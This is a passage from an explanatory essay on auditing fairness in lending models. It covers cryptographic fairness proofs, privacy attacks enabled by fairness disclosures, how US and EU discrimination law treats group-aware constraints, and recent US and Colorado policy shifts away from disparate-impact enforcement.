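A truthful record of the training program can also fail to reveal discrimination in the data. A bank could relabel past approvals in group B as refusals and then train on the altered data without any constraint. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". It combines records of where data came from with cryptographic proofs of which data the training used.

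*Atlas* (2025) uses secure hardware to make such records harder to forge, but its protection does not yet fully cover the specialised chips used for machine learning. It leaves checking a model's actual properties to future work.

### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

The simplest zero-knowledge proof of fairness tests a secret model on a public dataset, but the result may not hold for people outside that dataset. *FairZK* instead uses summary statistics about a population, such as census figures, so its proof covers any applicants who fit those statistics. A bank whose applicants differ from the census population would need different statistics.

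*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) checks the decisions customers actually receive. The company commits to one model, and the auditor later verifies a sample of its answers and compares approval rates between groups. This also detects a company that switches models after certification. Each customer's query takes 0.23 seconds, and the later audit takes about ten seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters. The method requires data on each customer's group, which many lenders do not record.

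The choice of test data matters as much as the cryptography. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to a company that knows the audit data in advance. It recommends testing on fresh data that had no influence on the model.

A proof that a model meets one requirement also doesn't show that it meets any other. The bank in the earlier example refused every woman from group B, yet it could prove that it approves men and women at the same rate.

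### The privacy cost of disclosure

Disclosing information about a model's fairness can reveal people's protected attributes. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who knows everything in a model's training data except one protected attribute. The attacker guesses it from the other features, then corrects the guesses using the knowledge that the model is fair. For example, if a model approves men and women equally often, guesses that imply very different approval rates must include mistakes.

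The table shows how many of the attacker's guesses were right when the model satisfied statistical parity. The attacker already had the model's predictions, so the improvement comes from the information about fairness.

| Data and hidden attribute | First guess | Told that the model satisfies parity | Had to infer the fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 81.4% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Income survey, race | 71.5% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
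| Health insurance survey, age group | 86.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |

Keeping the fairness rule secret gives little protection, because an attacker can usually work it out from the model's behaviour. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a result, doesn't prevent this, since the attacker relies on group totals.

The added risk is real but limited, because most of the first guesses were already right and the attacker needed detailed records that few outsiders have. Other studies give mixed results. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) found that fairness methods did not necessarily expose more information to existing attacks, but that attacks designed for fair models revealed more. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) proves that enforcing equalized odds can limit what an attacker learns about group attributes.

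Publishing readable models also creates a privacy risk. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) shows that rule lists and decision trees reveal information about the people in their training data.

Publishing a discriminatory rule could reveal even more about people's group membership than publishing a fair one. If a bank announces that it approves no one in group B, anyone who learns that a person got a loan from it also learns that the person is not in B. The bank could avoid this by showing its rules only to an auditor, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that existing defences against manipulated audits assume an honest auditor, so they don't protect against one who colludes with the company.

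## How discrimination law treats rules that name a group

An auditor may be able to read every formula in a bank's constraint file, but someone must still decide which rules are lawful. A rule that names group B may correct a disadvantage or impose one. Courts in the United States and Europe distinguish between treating people differently because of a protected attribute and applying a neutral rule that hurts one group more. A constraint written to help a group and applied only during training fits neither category well.

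### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

In US law, *disparate treatment* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, without a business need that justifies it. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company had required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test, which disadvantaged Black applicants and had little to do with job performance. The company lost, although lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

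Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing, including home loans. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII as a three-step test. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, so whether it applies to ordinary lending depends on how agencies and courts read the statute.

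In EU law, *direct discrimination* means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. EU directives apply both ideas to race and sex in services such as lending, but mostly leave age in lending to national law.

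Neither disparate treatment nor direct discrimination requires hostility, so a good motive alone does not legally justify a bank in treating group A worse to help group B.

### Four rules for one bank

Suppose that A and B are ethnic groups and the bank is considering four rules.

| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone in B | disparate treatment | direct discrimination |
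| Refuse everyone from the postcode where most of B lives | disparate treatment if the bank chose the postcode because of B; otherwise possibly disparate impact | direct discrimination if ethnicity was the reason; otherwise indirect unless justified |
| Train the model to approve A and B at the same rate | disputed | unsettled |
| Approve B at a lower score than A | disparate treatment of A unless an exception applies | direct discrimination against A unless national law allows it |

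The rule against B is the easy case, and resembles the age limits that iTutorGroup allegedly programmed into its software.

Whether the postcode rule counts as intentional discrimination depends on why the bank chose it. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 applicants from B and 10 of the 100 from A live in one district. The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for US federal agencies, takes a narrow view of discrimination. Even so, according to its *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral characteristic because it expects that characteristic to correlate with a protected one. This would include a bank that picked the district to avoid lending to B.

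If the bank picked the district for its high default rate, only disparate impact could apply. The bank would defend the rule as a business need. An applicant could reply that people's own repayment records predict default equally well and exclude fewer people from B.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar rule in CHEZ, in 2015. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters about six metres up, out of residents' reach, in a district where most people were Roma. The court held that this was direct discrimination if ethnicity was the reason for it. It also allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to complain, which suggests that the ten applicants from A who live in the bank's excluded district could too.

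Discriminatory purpose is harder to prove when a model learns from past decisions to mark down applicants from a particular postcode, because nobody chose to penalize that postcode. US applicants would then usually have to rely on disparate impact.

The lower cut-off names the group openly. If the bank requires a score of 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B, two people who score 0.45 get different decisions because of their group. US lenders have had a partial exception for *special purpose credit programmes*, which extend credit to people who might otherwise not get it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says it tightened its approach to these programmes in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Mondaq reports that the bureau was concerned that for-profit programmes based on race, colour, national origin or sex may raise constitutional problems.

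EU law lets member states permit *positive action* (measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages), but a bank can't give itself that permission. In hiring cases, the Court of Justice has accepted preferences for women that leave room to consider each candidate individually and rejected automatic ones, and a lower cut-off for everyone in B is automatic.

### When the model sees the group only in training

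A bank can equalise approval rates by using the group column to calculate the parity penalty in training, without making that column an input to the network. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods *disparate learning processes*. Training a Logic Tensor Network on a parity formula can be one such method.

Lipton and colleagues argue that the method can still treat the groups differently, even though it seems to solve the legal problem by producing similar results for them without giving the model anyone's group. Suppose the other features x reveal the group z exactly, so that z = g(x) for some function g. Any model f(x, z) that uses the group can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking the group as an input. They consider the rewritten model no less legally suspect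 than the original.

If the features only partly reveal who belongs to the group, the model favours people who resemble its members. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had always hired on work experience alone. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women five, and the women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates favoured applicants with long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and selected some less experienced men with long hair.

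A network without the group column could do the same with the bank's district. If it raised scores there to help B, the 10 residents from A would also benefit, and the 20 applicants from B who live elsewhere would not.

Lipton and colleagues also ran a test on real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. In the half of the records kept for testing, the parity constraint changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, five of them women.

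They recommend separate cut-offs instead, and prove that these give the best accuracy of any method that reaches a given level of parity when the true probabilities are known. Separate cut-offs also keep each group's members in order of merit, and engineers can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses. On the admissions data, the constraint raised women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate cut-offs raised it to about 100%, with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

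These results leave a bank with an awkward choice, because the lower cut-off helps B more precisely but also uses group membership most plainly. However, *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* is a technical paper, and a proof that two models make the same decisions does not show that a court must treat them alike.

Several legal scholars think it does matter at what stage a company uses the attribute. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim argued that employers may check a model for bias and change it for future applicants. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), she added that courts should first ask whether a use of race makes anyone worse off because of their race, and require a special justification only if it does. If a bank uses group membership to discover that its records understate B's repayments, and then corrects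 those records, it does not lower the score of anyone in A. Deborah Hellman went further in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that a model may sometimes use race to decide how to interpret other facts about a person.

These arguments fit some constraints better than others. Correcting a wrong label does not deny anyone a deserved loan, but enforcing parity may do so when the groups actually repay at different rates. In the earlier example, the bank refuses ten creditworthy people in A to reach 50 approvals in each group.

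### The court cases on both sides

Kim's argument relies on a particular reading of Ricci v. DeStefano, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Court ruled against the city because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. But the Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it fairly for people of every race.

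On Kim's reading, the city erred by taking away results that candidates had already earned. Training a model with a constraint before anyone applies is more like designing a test. Lipton and colleagues also note that disparate learning processes are consistent with this part of the ruling.

In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues from Ricci that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The victims, on this view, are the members of the group whose share the action is meant to reduce. A parity constraint that lowers A's approvals from 60 to 50 could therefore be unlawful even if the model never receives anyone's race. The opinion relies partly on concurring and dissenting judges, so it goes further than Ricci.

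If courts adopt this view, a written constraint such as "make the approval rates of A and B equal" becomes evidence against the bank, because it records an intention to change the balance between groups. An auditor wants the bank to keep the formula and explain its purpose, but a bank worried about lawsuits from members of A might delete it, which would also make a discriminatory rule harder to find.

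Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions, is the case most directly relevant to the lower cut-off. The Court reasoned that places are limited, so favouring some applicants because of their race disadvantages others. The same is true when a bank can fund only a fixed number of loans. The case concerned universities, not lenders, and the Court did not settle whether an organisation may use race to test a model or correct its training data.

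A case now before the Supreme Court may clarify how the law treats neutral rules with a corrective aim. On October 19, 2026, the Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The district had begun to consider poverty at pupils' previous schools, and the share of Asian American pupils then fell. Parents say the district intended that fall. The district calls its current policy a colour-blind lottery. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were still not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants.

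Under that test, applicants from A could hardly challenge a parity rule, since approving 50% of each group gives A its proportional share of approvals. If the Supreme Court rejects the test, they could point to the fall in their approval rate from 60% to 50%. The ruling would apply directly to public schools and only by analogy to a private bank.

In Europe the closest precedent concerns insurance. An EU directive had let countries allow different premiums for men and women if accurate statistics showed that their risks differed. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down this exception, with effect from December 2012, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats. Insurers therefore cannot charge a man more because of his sex, even if men make more claims. By the same reasoning, a bank could not defend a separate cut-off for women merely by showing that it makes predictions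 more accurate.

After the judgment, the European Commission issued guidance saying that insurers could still use sex in calculations about their customers as a whole. They could also use features that correlate with sex if those features were risk factors in their own right. This resembles the distinction between training and decisions, but the guidance does not cover a model that learns to use hair length as a substitute for sex.

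### Using sensitive data under the EU AI Act

A bank can't enforce parity between ethnic groups without knowing, or guessing, who belongs to them. EU data protection law restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally made an exception for companies that needed such data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, which include those used to score individuals' credit.

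Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI widened this exception and moved it to a new Article 4a. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, they took effect on July 27, 2026, and also postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a company may process the data only if this is "strictly necessary" and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The company must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

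Article 4a also covers companies that supply or use AI systems not classed as high-risk. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes this wider permission as exceptional and limits it to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. Mondaq reports that data protection authorities supported the practical aim but warned against weakening privacy rights. The final agreement restored the strict necessity test, which the original proposal had relaxed.

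This permission covers finding and correcting bias, but a correction may still break discrimination law. A constraint that uses ethnicity only in training is compatible with the duty to delete the data, but a lower cut-off for B would require the bank to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to remove disparate impact from federal enforcement as far as possible. The order required all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review pending ones, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025).

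On June 12, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the credit act bans only intentional discrimination. It contrasted the act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected attribute, with other statutes that refer to the effects of an action. In 2018 the same office had informally advised that the act could reasonably be read to cover disparate impact. The CFPB's new rule followed in July. On August 7 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced that it would no longer bring disparate impact cases, as the law firm Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* reports.

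The Justice Department could not make the same argument about Title VII, whose text includes disparate impact, so it proposed a much weaker version of the doctrine. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A hiring model that predicted performance only slightly better than chance might meet that standard.

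Federal officials give several reasons. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that almost every practice affects groups differently, so companies can protect themselves only by balancing their decisions by race. It adds that a disparity may have causes outside the company. It also objects to a common method of guessing people's race from their surname and address, which regulators have used when lenders have no records of race. Critics say this method often misclassifies minorities.

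Supporters reply that disparate impact law targets only unjustified barriers. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test for any hiring device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows also warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of 14 states say that disparate impact remains lawful and enforceable, and that it helps expose hidden or unintentional bias.

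The two sides disagree partly about how well courts can find intent. The FTC says judges have long experience of seeing through neutral excuses. That experience helps if a bank has left emails or a constraint file behind. If the bank trained a model with a soft constraint against B and deleted the formula, the unequal results may be the only evidence, and the dispute is then about whether those results are enough.

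Disparate impact is still part of US law. Neither the president nor an agency can repeal a statute, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out. Workers can still sue under Title VII because the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Mondaq adds that liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so the postcode rule is riskier for a mortgage lender than for a car lender.

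### Colorado and the argument about accuracy

A 2024 Colorado law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take care to avoid *algorithmic discrimination*, but it never took effect. After industry objected and the federal government backed a challenge to state AI laws, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law covers automated systems used for "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The privacy group EPIC notes that it also no longer requires companies to run risk management programmes.

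The FTC objects even to Colorado's revised law, which is weaker than the original. In July 2026, following an executive order from the previous December, it proposed a policy on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that customers expect accurate answers, so a company may be deceiving them if it steers its system away from accuracy, even to obey a state law. The FTC contends that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it in this way. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the revised Colorado law still concerns the agency because a developer could be liable for discrimination by its customers, and might change its model to reduce that risk.

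The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that more than a decade of research contradicts the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.

Each side is right about some constraints. Undoing prejudiced refusals, like those in Mary's neighbourhood, makes a model more accurate about repayment. But in the running example, a parity rule that approves 50 people from each group must treat ten future defaulters in B as good risks. A developer who sold the resulting score as a plain estimate of repayment would mislead the bank.

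The same developer could leave the estimate alone and apply a separate cut-off to each group afterwards. Lipton and colleagues prefer this partly because constraints in training distort the predicted probabilities, so nobody can say exactly what the scores mean. Separate cut-offs would answer much of the FTC's complaint about accuracy, but they would require the bank to use each applicant's group, which the Justice Department regards as discrimination. The FTC's proposal also lets developers avoid deceiving customers by truthfully disclosing what the model aims to do. For a model trained on a parity constraint, that would mean telling the bank that the score includes an adjustment between groups.
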